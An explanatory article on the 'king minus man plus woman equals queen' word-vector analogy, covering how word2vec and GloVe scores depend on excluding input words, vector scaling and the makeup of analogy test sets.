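# The "king minus man plus woman equals queen" demonstration and the evaluation artifacts behind it

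## What does the demonstration claim, and how is the answer found?

"King minus man plus woman equals queen" is a demonstration from natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. It uses word vectors, also called word embeddings, which are lists of usually a few hundred numbers that each represent one word. A program learns these vectors from which words appear near each other in text. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector very close to the one for *queen*. No one had given the program definitions or gender labels. Many readers took the result as proof that such models store a concept like gender as a direction in space.

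Recent papers still use the example. *An empirical investigation into the properties of standard word embeddings* (2026) prints it with an equals sign, and *ICA Lens* (2026), a study of the components inside current language models, describes it as the classical way to summarise how words relate. Other researchers have found that the answer depends on a rule that excludes the three input words as answers, and on *queen* already being close to *king* before any arithmetic.

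### How a program learns a word vector

The best-known program for learning word vectors is word2vec, which Google released in 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described the two learning schemes behind it. In the continuous bag-of-words scheme (CBOW), the program predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the words around it, four on each side in the best-performing version. In the skip-gram scheme, the program instead starts with one word and predicts the words up to ten places before and after it. After each prediction, the program adjusts the numbers in the vectors to make similar predictions slightly more accurate.

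For skip-gram, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, gave the objective in full. Each word w has an input vector v(w) and an output vector v′(w), and the probability of finding word o near word w is

p(o | w) = exp(v′(o) · v(w)) / Σₓ exp(v′(x) · v(w)),

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products, and x runs over the whole vocabulary. With hundreds of thousands of words that sum is too expensive to compute at every step. Their cheaper substitute, negative sampling, draws a handful of random words for each true neighbour and trains the vectors to tell the neighbour from the random draws. Either way, the dot product rises for words that occur together. *King* and *queen* share many neighbours (throne, crown, reign), so training pulls their input vectors towards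 the same output vectors, and the two end up near each other. That nearness matters a great deal later on.

GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning of Stanford published in 2014, first counts how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole text. It then fits vectors so that the dot product of two words, plus a constant for each, approximates the logarithm of their count. Korchinski and Bahri (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that the two programs look different but both rely on how often words occur together. Both also give each word a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Students in the course described in *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025) noticed that *mole* has the same vector in every context.

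To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out. On the page for Google's *word2vec*, the words closest to *france* are *spain* at 0.68, *belgium* at 0.67 and *netherlands* at 0.65, with *germany* further down at 0.56. (The page labels these figures "cosine distance", though a higher number means a closer word.) Such values are high, since two directions picked at random in a space of 300 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

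### The offset method

The demonstration is an analogy question. In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) wrote such questions as a : a* :: b : b*, read as "a is to a* as b is to b*". In this case, the question is man : woman :: king : queen, with *queen* hidden. The format comes from the SAT, the American college admission test, through earlier work on similarity between word pairs. The words a, a* and b are the input words; b is the source word and b* is the target word. The difference a* − a, here woman minus man, is the offset.

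To answer the question, the program scales every vector to length one and computes b − a + a*, that is, king − man + woman. The result is a point in the space, and in general no word sits exactly there. So the program computes the cosine similarity between that point and every word in the vocabulary and returns the best match. Levy and Goldberg named this procedure 3CosAdd and wrote the exclusion rule into its definition:

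answer = the word x, other than a, a* and b, with the highest cos(x, b − a + a*).

They also showed that the score breaks into three plain comparisons. For vectors of length one,

cos(x, b − a + a*) = [cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)] / ‖b − a + a*‖.

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. The program searches for a word that is similar to *king* and *woman* and dissimilar to *man*.

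Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, printed the numbers for this very question. These are the six best candidates:

| Candidate | Cosine with *king* | Cosine with *woman* | Cosine with *man* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| monarch | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| princess | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| crown prince | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| prince | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
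| kings | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

For *queen* the three comparisons give 0.65 − 0.17 + 0.32 = 0.80. Dividing by the length of the vector *king* − *man* + *woman*, about 1.13 by these figures, gives the score of 0.71. Similarity to *king* contributes 0.65 of the 0.80, and the offset (*woman* − *man*) contributes the other 0.15.

*Queen* ranks first by a clear margin, but Church counts only two feminine singular nouns among the top ten, *queen* and *princess*. The correct count is three, because the table wrongly marks *queen consort* as masculine. Most of the others are royal words of the wrong gender or number. *King* itself is missing, although no word is more similar to *king*, because the word2vec software removes the input words before it ranks the rest.

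### From "very close" to "closest"

The wording of the claim changed within a year, among overlapping authors. In the Microsoft paper, where the example first appeared, Mikolov and colleagues wrote that the sum is "very close to" the vector for *queen*, which leaves open whether another word is closer. Their formula selects the word with the greatest cosine similarity and doesn't specify that any word be left out.

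In the first word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues cited this result in a stronger form, writing that the sum is "closest to" the vector for *queen*. They gave the exclusion rule pages later, with a different example. To find the word that is to *small* as *biggest* is to *big*, they search for the word nearest to the sum, and they add in parentheses that "we discard the input question words during this search". The second word2vec paper also separates the claim from the rule. Its introduction describes Madrid − Spain + France as closer to *Paris* "than to any other word vector", and a parenthesis in the results section excludes the input words. Google's page for the software went back to "close to".

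The authors disclosed the rule twice, and anyone who reran the experiment would have encountered it. But someone who read only the introductions would misunderstand which words the program had searched. Taken literally, "any other word vector" includes *Madrid* and *France*, but the experiments could only support the claim that *Paris* is the closest word when those two and *Spain* are excluded. The equals sign overstated the result further. Mikolov and colleagues themselves wrote "Paris - France + Italy = Rome" when listing examples, and king − man + woman = queen soon became the usual shorthand. Levy and Goldberg were more careful, writing that *queen* "can be roughly recovered" from the other three words.

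### The test sets and the scores of 2013

One example proves little, and the researchers also built large sets of questions. The set in the Microsoft paper, which later authors call MSR, has 8,000. To make it, Mikolov and colleagues took 100 frequent words from each of four grammatical classes, matched each word at random with five others from its class, and wrote questions about changes of form, such as "*good* is to *better* as *rough* is to what?" Their best vectors, each 1,600 numbers long, came from a recurrent neural network (a model that processes text word by word and keeps a running summary). Guessing gets a small fraction of one percent of the questions right, and an older technique, latent semantic analysis, reached 16.5% at best. The new vectors reached 39.6%, which was a real advance. But every question is about grammar rather than gender, so the score is not direct evidence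 about *king* and *queen*.

The Google test set, released with the first word2vec paper, introduced questions about gender. It has 19,544 questions on 14 relations, including capitals and countries, currencies, plurals, comparatives and male-female pairs. Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs by hand for each relation, then combined them so that one pair supplies the example and another the question. Only an exact match counts as correct, so a synonym is marked wrong. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) lists 506 questions for the gender relation, which is 23 × 22, since each of the 23 pairs serves as the example for the other 22.

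| Vectors | Numbers per word | Words of training text | Semantic questions | Grammatical questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 8.6% | 36.5% | 24.6% |
| CBOW | 300 | 783 million | 15.5% | 53.1% | 36.1% |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 783 million | 50.0% | 55.9% | 53.3% |
| CBOW | 1,000 | 6 billion | 57.3% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1% | 65.1% | 65.6% |

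Mikolov and colleagues published these accuracies in the first word2vec paper. In the second, skip-gram vectors with negative sampling reached 61% after training on a billion words of news. The top row shows vectors from a recurrent network, the kind that had produced the king example. They failed more than nine in ten of the semantic questions, the group that includes gender, so the king example was one of their better results. Word2vec did far better, and Church later measured 85% on the gender questions with vectors that Google had trained on news text.

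The 506 gender questions come from crossing only 23 pairs, so the sample is smaller than it looks. They also make up under 3% of the whole set. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) reports that the two relations linking capitals to countries supply 56.72% of the semantic questions. A high overall score therefore reflects performance on capitals and countries more than on gender pairs such as king and queen. Church also noticed that every word in the Google set appears in at least two of the four positions, and that the whole set uses only 905 different words. In 85% of cases, the third word of a question is enough to determine the answer. Church exploited this with a deliberate cheat that scored 98.7%.

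Gladkova and colleagues built a more balanced collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations of 50 word pairs each, with ten relations from each of four types: inflection (*student*, *students*), word formation (*able*, *unable*), dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and world knowledge. Male-female pairs such as *actor* and *actress* are one of the 40 relations. Where a question has several good answers, any of them counts as correct. Gladkova and colleagues give the total as 99,200 questions, but Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, give 98,000, which equals 40 × 50 × 49. GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS. The offset method evidently works much better for some relations than others, and the relations it works well for make up much of the Google set.

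### Three claims in one equation

People who repeat the equation may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The most literal claim is that *queen* is the nearest word in the vocabulary to king − man + woman. None of the scores above can confirm this, because they were all computed under the exclusion rule. Testing the claim requires keeping *king*, *man* and *woman* as candidates, and Linzen found that when the input words are kept, the nearest word is nearly always one of them.

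A weaker claim is that adding the offset *woman − man* to *king* moves *queen* up the ranking, even if the sum does not land on *queen*. Church's figures support this for the one question they cover. *Kings* is more similar to *king* than *queen* is (0.71 against 0.65), so a program that ignored the offset would not have answered *queen*. Testing the claim across a whole test set requires comparing the offset method with methods that leave the offset out. Linzen worries that in many pairs the target word is already the source word's nearest neighbour. For example, *screaming* is so close to *scream* that almost any small offset would produce the right answer.

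The most ambitious claim, and the one that made the example famous, is that all male-female pairs differ along one shared direction. In the Microsoft paper, Mikolov and colleagues assumed that pairs in the same relation share "the same constant offset", and they drew three male-female pairs with parallel arrows. If the assumption held exactly, queen − king would equal woman − man, the sum would equal *queen*, and no exclusion rule would be necessary. Offsets that are parallel but differ in length would still share a direction, but the sum could then fall short of *queen* or overshoot it. Korchinski and Bahri describe the theoretical origin of such regularities as still unclear.

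A single set of four words cannot settle this, and it does not isolate gender, because the same equation rearranges into king − man = queen − woman, which is about royalty. *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* uses that version, teaching students that the line from *man* to *king* runs roughly parallel to the line from *woman* to *queen*. Test-set accuracy does not directly measure whether offsets are parallel either, because the offset method also gives higher scores to words near the source word. Levy and Goldberg tried a rule that uses direction alone. For man : woman :: king : ?, it picks the word x for which x − king is most nearly parallel to woman − man. On the Google set, this rule was 14.5% accurate, against 62.7% for the offset method with the same vectors. Levy and Goldberg explain that in this example the rule tends to find feminine words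 unrelated to royalty.

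## Which word is nearest when the input words may be answers?

The nearest word to king − man + woman is *king*, and *queen* usually comes second. Huber made this point in a 2019 post for the Netherlands eScience Center, adding that many courses and tutorials never mention it.

Thormeyer (2021), in *How do I subtract and add vectors with gensim KeyedVectors?*, asked the mailing list of Gensim, a Python library for word vectors, why two ways of computing king minus man plus woman gave different answers. Both used the word2vec vectors that Google trained on about 100 billion words of news. The library's analogy function returned *queen* with a score of 0.71, while adding and subtracting the vectors by hand and then looking up the nearest word returned *king* with 0.80. Gordon Mohr, another member of the list, replied that the analogy function excludes the input words from its answers. The function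 also scales each vector to length one before adding, which the calculation by hand did not do, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

A fuller ranking exists for fastText, a program that builds word vectors partly from sequences of letters. Rasa's *Failing Word Analogies*, an online lesson with code, lists the words nearest to *king* alone, to king − man + woman, and to king − slow + fast, a sum that has nothing to do with gender. These are some of the results, converted from distances to cosine similarities:

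| Word | *king* alone | king − man + woman | king − slow + fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| queen | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| kings | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| prince | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

*King* is the nearest word in all three columns. King − man + woman is slightly less similar to *queen* than *king* itself is, but its similarity to *kings* and *prince* falls much more, so *queen* rises from third place to second. Adding fast − slow instead leaves *queen* third. So the woman − man offset does favour the feminine word for this one question, but not by enough to put *queen* ahead of *king*.

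### How the software drops the input words

Someone who runs the demonstration in Gensim sees *queen* at the top of the list and no trace of *king*. The source code of Gensim (2018) shows that the function most_similar first runs the offset method over the whole vocabulary, *king* included. If the user wants ten answers to a question with three input words, the function selects the best thirteen, deletes any input words and returns the first ten of the rest. The function's documentation explains each setting but doesn't mention the deletion, which is described only in a comment inside the code: "ignore (don't return) keys from the input".

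The analogy function deletes the input words by name, so when a user passes in an already computed vector, as Thormeyer did, it has no names to delete and returns *king*. In *Linguistic Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), Contessi, Fosci and Psaila wrote out the nearest-word search and the analogy function formally and found that, once all vectors have length one, the deletion is the only difference between them. In their drawing of trains − train + dog, the nearest word is *dog*, but the analogy function skips it and returns *dogs*.

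Gensim's function for scoring a whole test set calls most_similar by default, so the rule also applies to its accuracy figures. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, had to edit both Gensim and Google's original word2vec code to turn the rule off. They suspected that few people in the field knew about it, and the reactions to their first draft confirmed this. Even Church, whose table leaves out *king*, describes word2vec as solving analogies by "trying all words" in the vocabulary.

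### Scores with and without the rule

Linzen was among the first to drop the rule against returning input words for a whole test set. He trained skip-gram vectors on British web pages and Wikipedia, using five words of context on each side, and ran the Google set. The offset method scored 60% with the rule. Without it, the program returned the source word b (*king*, in the example) in 93% of cases, a* (*woman*) in 5%, and never a (*man*). All other words, including the right answer, made up the remaining 2% or so. Rogers and colleagues repeated the test on BATS. The source word again dominated, a* made up as much as 30% of the answers in two of the four relation types, and the right answer was about as rare as the first input word, a.

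Nissim and colleagues point out that every question in the Google set has four different words, so an input word is never the right answer. Allowing input words as answers can therefore lower the score but never raise it. The gap between the two scores is the share of questions that the program gets right only because input words are excluded. In those questions, the right word ranks ahead of the rest of the vocabulary but behind at least one input word.

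| Test | Vectors | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen | Skip-gram, 5-word window | 60% | at most about 2% |
| Schluter | GloVe, 50 dimensions | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| Schluter | GloVe, 100 dimensions | 63.2% | 33.5% |
| Schluter | GloVe, 300 dimensions | 71.9% | 19.4% |
| Nissim and colleagues, 3CosAdd | word2vec, Google News | 71% | 21% |
| Nissim and colleagues, 3CosMul | word2vec, Google News | 73% | 45% |

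The GloVe figures come from Schluter's *The word analogy testing caveat* (2018), which used vectors that GloVe's makers had trained on six billion words of Wikipedia and news. The standard score rises steadily as the vectors get longer. The unrestricted score rises by three points between 50 and 100 dimensions, then drops by fourteen. The rule accounts for about a third of the correct answers at 50 dimensions and almost three quarters at 300. Scores on the MSR set follow the same pattern, and the unrestricted score rises from 20.4% to 24.9% before falling to 11.9%. A researcher would therefore choose 300 dimensions by the standard score but 100 by the unrestricted score. When the program returned an input word, it was the source word 99% of the time.

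3CosMul, which Levy and Goldberg proposed as an improvement on the offset method, loses much less. It multiplies and divides the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them:

score(x) = cos(x, b) · cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001),

where the small constant prevents division by zero. Church's figures for the king question suggest why this helps. *Queen* scores 0.65 × 0.32 / 0.17, or about 1.2. For *king* itself the first factor is 1, so its score is its similarity to *woman* divided by its similarity to *man*, and that comes out below 1 if *king* is closer to *man*. *Queen* then wins with *king* still in the running. Under addition, being closer to *woman* than to *man* earned *queen* only 0.15, while under multiplication it nearly doubles the score. Even so, 3CosMul gives up 28 points across the whole test set when the rule goes.

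Nissim and colleagues also tried a formula from research on social bias, which looks for pairs of nearby words whose offset is parallel to that of a given pair. It scored 6% on the Google set with its usual restrictions and 11% without them. Lifting the exclusion rule cannot have caused the increase, because no correct answer in that set is an input word. The increase probably came from lifting a second restriction, which limited the search to the 50,000 most frequent words.

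### What scaling the vectors does

Schluter objects to a further convention, the scaling of every vector to length one before the test. The GloVe vectors are on average four to five times that long, and their lengths vary. She ran the Google set with and without scaling:

| GloVe dimensions | Rule, scaled | Rule, unscaled | No rule, scaled | No rule, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.2% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 18.0% |
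| 100 | 63.2% | 49.9% | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| 300 | 71.9% | 65.3% | 19.4% | 25.9% |

With the exclusion rule, scaling raises the score at every size and more than doubles it at 50 dimensions. Schluter concludes that much of the success in analogy testing was misleading and came from placing the whole vocabulary on a sphere, which removes differences in vector length.

Her own figures are mixed. Without the exclusion rule, scaling raises the score at 50 dimensions, makes almost no difference at 100 and lowers it by more than six points at 300. What scaling removes is also less clear than she suggests. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a candidate's vector, so when the program ranks words by cosine, scaling can only change how much each of the three input words counts in the sum. If the vector for *man* were twice as long as the one for *woman*, for example, the unscaled sum would give *man*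 twice the weight of *woman*. For the 300-dimensional vectors that people mostly use, scaling also has a smaller effect than the exclusion rule. Dropping scaling lowers the score on the standard test by 7 points, while dropping the rule lowers it by 52.

### Scores by type of relation

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, ran BATS with and without the rule on six sets of vectors. Two of them, dict2vec and Numberbatch, draw on dictionaries or a database of general knowledge as well as on text. The last two come from the language models BERT and GPT-2, and are the fixed vectors that these models assign to a word before they process its context. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with the rule, then without it:

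| Vectors | Inflection | Word formation | Dictionary relations | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6 → 9.9 | 15.8 → 0.5 | 6.3 → 0.6 | 19.8 → 20.3 |
| GloVe | 64.5 → 22.4 | 16.7 → 2.2 | 8.0 → 0.8 | 28.1 → 12.2 |
| dict2vec | 50.3 → 0.1 | 12.7 → 0.0 | 3.0 → 0.6 | 16.2 → 5.0 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0 → 22.6 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 0.4 → 0.6 | 5.6 → 6.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 → 1.8 | 28.8 → 22.9 | 0.2 → 1.5 | 4.1 → 7.3 |
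| GPT-2 | 11.9 → 1.9 | 35.9 → 24.8 | 0.3 → 1.1 | 1.4 → 5.0 |

Scores fall most on inflection, the grammatical type on which most vectors do best. Word2vec loses six in seven of its correct inflection answers, and dict2vec loses nearly all of its own. Male-female pairs belong to the world-knowledge type, where scores fall for two sets of vectors and rise slightly for the other four.

### Why the figures differ

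The unrestricted scores for ordinary word vectors range from almost zero to about a third, partly because the questions differ. Nissim and colleagues and Fournier and colleagues used the same Google News vectors. Without the rule excluding input words, these vectors score 21% on the Google set but only 8% on BATS, averaged over its four types. The standard score falls just as steeply proportionally, from 71% to 28%, so BATS is harder with or without the rule. On both sets, the unrestricted score is a little under a third of the standard score.

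Linzen's vectors kept 2% at most and the Google News vectors kept 21%, although both are word2vec vectors and both were tested on the Google set. The most likely causes of the difference are therefore the training text and the training settings, which neither paper varied with the rule switched off. Schluter's results show how much one setting can matter, since GloVe scored 14 points lower with 300 dimensions than with 100.

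The studies also calculate their scores differently. Schluter gives each question equal weight, so capitals dominate her score. Nissim and colleagues average over the relations, which gives gender the same weight as any other relation. When a word was missing from the vocabulary, Schluter substituted the average of all the vectors, while Rogers and colleagues dropped the question. These choices probably affect the scores less than the vectors and test sets do, but they make it pointless to compare scores as close as 19% and 21%.

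### Is the rule fair?

The rule has a reasonable defence, which Linzen himself states in a footnote. A person who understood the question would not answer "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to *king*". Formal definitions of analogy also traditionally require four different terms. On this view, a program loses marks on the unrestricted test for answers that a sensible person would rule out.

Linzen replies that such a rule may well improve an analogy solver, but that the solver's success is then weaker evidence about how the vectors lie in space. This seems right. A person rejects *king* because they have understood the question, while the program rejects it because a programmer excluded the input words before it compared anything. The rule removes only three words from a vocabulary that in Church's case had 300,000, but in Linzen's test one of those three was the nearest word in 98% of cases.

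Excluding the input words is fine for a tool that completes analogies, but neither score is reliable evidence of a shared male-female direction. When input words are allowed as answers, *queen* must be nearer to the result than *king*, the word the sum started from, so a real but modest regularity could fail the test. Fournier and colleagues therefore take the low scores as a reason to abandon the test, not as proof that word vectors lack regularities.

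Some measures avoid the dilemma. Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, recommend reporting the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, averaged over all questions. If *king* stayed on the list and *queen* came second, *queen* would earn half a point. Rogers and colleagues tested a method called LRCos, which first learns from many examples what the target words have in common, such as being feminine, and then looks for the word closest to *king* that fits. It did just as well without the exclusion rule as with it. So a program that learns from more than one pair can recover this kind of information from word vectors without being told to skip the input words.

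### When the right answer is an input word

The defence of the rule assumes that the right answer is never one of the input words. Rogers and colleagues give a counterexample: *snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what? A person would say *white*, but the rule excludes it. They noticed the problem because the offset method generally does better the more similar a* and b* are, yet its accuracy dropped when their similarity exceeded 0.9. That group includes the questions where a* and b* are the same word, which the method cannot get right. They found such questions in BATS among countries and their languages, things and their colours, and animals and their young or their shelters.

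Nissim and colleagues add further kinds of analogy whose answer is one of the input words. *Cat* and *dog* are both animals, so *animal* is the answer for either. *Silver* is to *gold* as *bronze* is to *silver*. Some words have the same spelling in both roles: the past tense of *split* is *split*, the past tense of *read* is spelled *read*, and the capital of Singapore is Singapore. Word2vec and GloVe have one vector per spelling, so the source and target words share a vector. The rule against returning input words also kept *doctor* from being an answer to the much-quoted question "*man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to what?"

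Questions like these also explain why word2vec scored slightly higher on world knowledge without the rule (20.3% against 19.8%), a rise that Fournier and colleagues don't explain. Removing the rule only adds candidates, so a word that was already a candidate must still be nearer than all the earlier ones. The only questions that can turn from wrong to right are therefore those whose right answer the rule had barred. If nothing else differed between the two runs, word2vec must have gained more correct answers on those questions than it lost on others.

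The rest of their table is consistent with this. The score rises in seven of its 24 pairs when input words are allowed as answers, and all seven are in world knowledge or dictionary relations. Many words in those categories share an answer, since Spanish is the language of several countries, for example, and several animals are reptiles. All twelve scores fall in inflection and word formation, where nearly every word has its own form.

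The 20.3% is no better a measure of what the vectors contain, because dropping the rule that made these questions impossible makes them too easy. In the sugar question, *white* is part of the sum, so the program may return it for that reason alone. For *split*, the program only has to return the source word, which it does most of the time whatever the question.

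## Why does the sum stay closest to king?

The cosine similarity of *king* with itself is 1, while its similarity with *queen* is 0.65. Adding the offset, *woman* minus *man*, narrows this gap but does not close it. The contribution needed from the offset can be calculated with simple algebra, but the reason it falls short is disputed.

### One large similarity can outweigh the rest

The offset method rewards a word for being similar to b and a* and unlike a, and Levy and Goldberg point out that one large term can decide such a total. Their example is the question "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?" The answer should be *Iraq*, which is a country, like England, and shares its geography and culture with Baghdad. The offset method returns *Mosul*, another Iraqi city. These are the cosine similarities in their skip-gram vectors:

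| Candidate | With *Baghdad* | With *England* | With *London* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.755 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| Iraq | 0.631 | 0.153 | 0.130 |

*Iraq* does better than *Mosul* on the two comparisons that separate countries from cities. It is 0.023 more similar to *England* and 0.011 less similar to *London*. But *Mosul* is 0.124 more similar to *Baghdad*, which is more than three times those two advantages combined. *Mosul* also scored higher with count-based vectors, in which each number records how strongly a word is associated with one neighbouring word.

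Levy and Goldberg see the same risk in the famous example, since *king* is more royal than it is masculine and royalty can outweigh gender. The effect is most extreme when the input words are allowed as answers, because *Baghdad* is then a candidate with a similarity of 1 to itself in the first column, as is *king* in the question about *queen*.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Their remedy was the multiplying rule, 3CosMul. Multiplication depends on ratios, so a difference of 0.02 matters much more between two small numbers than between two large ones. *Mosul* is 20% more similar to *Baghdad* than *Iraq* is, but *Iraq* is 18% more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, and dividing by the similarity to *London* gives *Iraq* another 8%. Together these outweigh the 20%, so *Iraq* scores 0.736 and *Mosul* 0.691.

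On the Google set, 3CosMul raised the accuracy of the skip-gram vectors from 63% to 67% and that of the count-based vectors from 45% to 68%. Levy and Goldberg had expected the imbalance to harm count-based vectors more, because in those vectors each aspect of a word's meaning depends on its own set of contexts, and the sets differ in size and weight.

The Baghdad example makes the remedy look stronger than it is for learned vectors. Cosines in such vectors can be negative, which causes problems when they are multiplied, so each cosine x is first converted to (x + 1)/2, as described in a footnote. The printed scores for *Iraq* and *Mosul* omit this step. Including it raises the similarity to *England* from 0.153 to 0.577 for *Iraq* and from 0.130 to 0.565 for *Mosul*. *Iraq*'s advantage on that comparison shrinks from 18% to 2%, and *Mosul* again scores higher overall, 0.87 to 0.83. Count-based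 vectors have no negative cosines and don't need the step, which may be another reason they gained so much more.

Many of the remaining errors were the same wrong answers repeated across different questions. With count-based vectors, *daughter* was the wrong answer to 47 gender questions. With skip-gram vectors, *Fresno* was the wrong answer to 82 questions about American cities and their states. Wrong answers that recurred at least ten times within a relation made up 39% of the skip-gram errors and 49% of the count-based ones.

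### How far the offset has to reach

Write o_a for the offset a* − a (woman − man) and o_b for the offset b* − b (queen − king). The sum is then b + o_a. Dividing by the length of the sum does not change the ranking, so plain dot products are enough to compare *queen* with *king*. With all word vectors at length one, *queen*'s lead over *king* is

Suppose b and b* are the vectors for "king" and "queen", scaled to length 1, o_a is the offset "woman" minus "man", and o_b is the offset "queen" minus "king". The dot product of the sum b + o_a with "queen", minus its dot product with "king", is (b + o_a) · b* − (b + o_a) · b = (b + o_a) · o_b = o_a · o_b − (1 − b · b*). The sum is therefore closer to "king" than to "queen" whenever the dot product of the two offsets is less than 1 minus the cosine similarity of "king" and "queen".

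The last step uses b · b = 1. The term 1 − b · b* is *king*'s lead over *queen* before the offset is added, and o_a · o_b is the amount by which the offset reduces that lead. *Queen* scores higher than *king* only if o_a · o_b is larger than 1 − b · b*.

Fournier and colleagues derived this condition and checked it on the 40 relations of BATS with the Google News vectors. On average, the offset's contribution was positive but smaller than the head start. For vectors not scaled to length one, the formula has an extra term for the difference in length between b and b*, but they found that term small enough to ignore.

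The condition also has a simple geometric meaning. The squared length of o_b is 2 − 2(b · b*), so the head start is exactly half of it, and *queen* beats *king* when

o_a · o_b > ½ ‖o_b‖².

Dividing both sides by ‖o_b‖ leaves the distance that o_a covers in the direction from *king* to *queen* on the left, and half the distance between those two words on the right. So the sum is nearer to *queen* only if the offset woman − man carries it more than halfway from *king* to *queen*. Movement perpendicular to that direction doesn't affect which of the two is nearer, though it may bring the sum closer to some third word.

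If θ is the angle between the two offsets, the condition becomes cos θ > ‖o_b‖ / (2‖o_a‖). How parallel they have to be therefore depends on their relative lengths:

| Length of o_a relative to o_b | Cosine must exceed | Angle must be under |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | impossible |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 51° |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60° |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 71° |
| 2 | 0.25 | 76° |

Two offsets of equal length must therefore be less than 60 degrees apart to pass this comparison. The equation requires an angle of zero, so the offsets can pass while far from parallel.

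### The calculation for king and queen

Four words have six pairwise cosines, and these settle the whole comparison. Church published the three that involve *queen*, for the Google News vectors. The other three below are illustrative:

| Pair | Cosine | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| king, queen | 0.65 | Church |
| queen, woman | 0.32 | Church |
| queen, man | 0.17 | Church |
| king, man | 0.23 | illustrative |
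| king, woman | 0.13 | illustrative |
| man, woman | 0.77 | illustrative |

Before division by the length of the sum, the two words score

king: 1 − 0.23 + 0.13 = 0.90

queen: 0.65 − 0.17 + 0.32 = 0.80.

The squared length of the sum is 3 + 2(−0.23 + 0.13 − 0.77) = 1.26, so its length is 1.12. Dividing by this gives a cosine of 0.80 for *king* and 0.71 for *queen*. The *queen* cosine agrees with Church's score and with the 0.7118 in PyLing's *Word2Vec through gensim* (2018), a notebook from the University of Pittsburgh that uses the same vectors.

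The offset reduces *king*'s lead over *queen* from 0.35 (1 − 0.65) to 0.10, a drop of about 70%. Measured along the line from *king* to *queen*, the sum has moved 36% of the way, and it would be closer to *queen* only past the halfway point. The offset woman − man has a length of 0.68, queen − king has a length of 0.84, and the angle between them is 64 degrees (cosine 0.44). If the two were equally long, any angle under 60 degrees would be enough to bring the sum closer to *queen*. Because woman − man is shorter, the angle would have to be under 52 degrees.

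The result doesn't depend much on the exact illustrative values. Before division, *queen* scores 0.80, which comes only from published cosines, and *king* scores 1 minus the difference between its similarity to *man* and its similarity to *woman*. *Queen* would score higher only if that difference were above 0.20, and here it is 0.10. Thormeyer's hand calculation also ranked *king* first, though it used vectors with their original lengths.

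The other two input words are much further from the sum: *woman* has a cosine of 0.32 with it, and *man* has a cosine of about zero. The source word b is closer to the sum than a* whenever a · a* is greater than a · b, so *king* is closer than *woman* whenever *man* is more similar to *woman* than to *king*. Most paired words meet that condition easily, which fits the 93% of cases in which Linzen's program returned the source word. The condition also suggests why a* turned up more often when Rogers and colleagues tested word formation and world knowledge. Pairs such as *happy* and *happiness* are probably less similar than a noun and its plural, and two countries may be more alike than a country and its language.

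Under 3CosMul, *queen* scores clearly higher than *king* only if we skip the step that converts each cosine x to (x + 1)/2. With that step, the same six cosines give *queen* a score of 0.93 and *king* 0.92.

### Are the offsets too short?

The most common explanation for why the sum stays closest to the source word is that offsets are small. Linzen wrote that if a* and a are very similar, adding their difference barely moves the source word b, and the nearest remaining word may be b's nearest neighbour. Rogers and colleagues concluded from their own unrestricted test that the offset typically has "a very small effect on the b vector". They suggested that singular and plural nouns are often so similar that subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing. Schluter likewise took the source word's dominance in her own test to mean that the two words of the example pair often cancel each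 other out.

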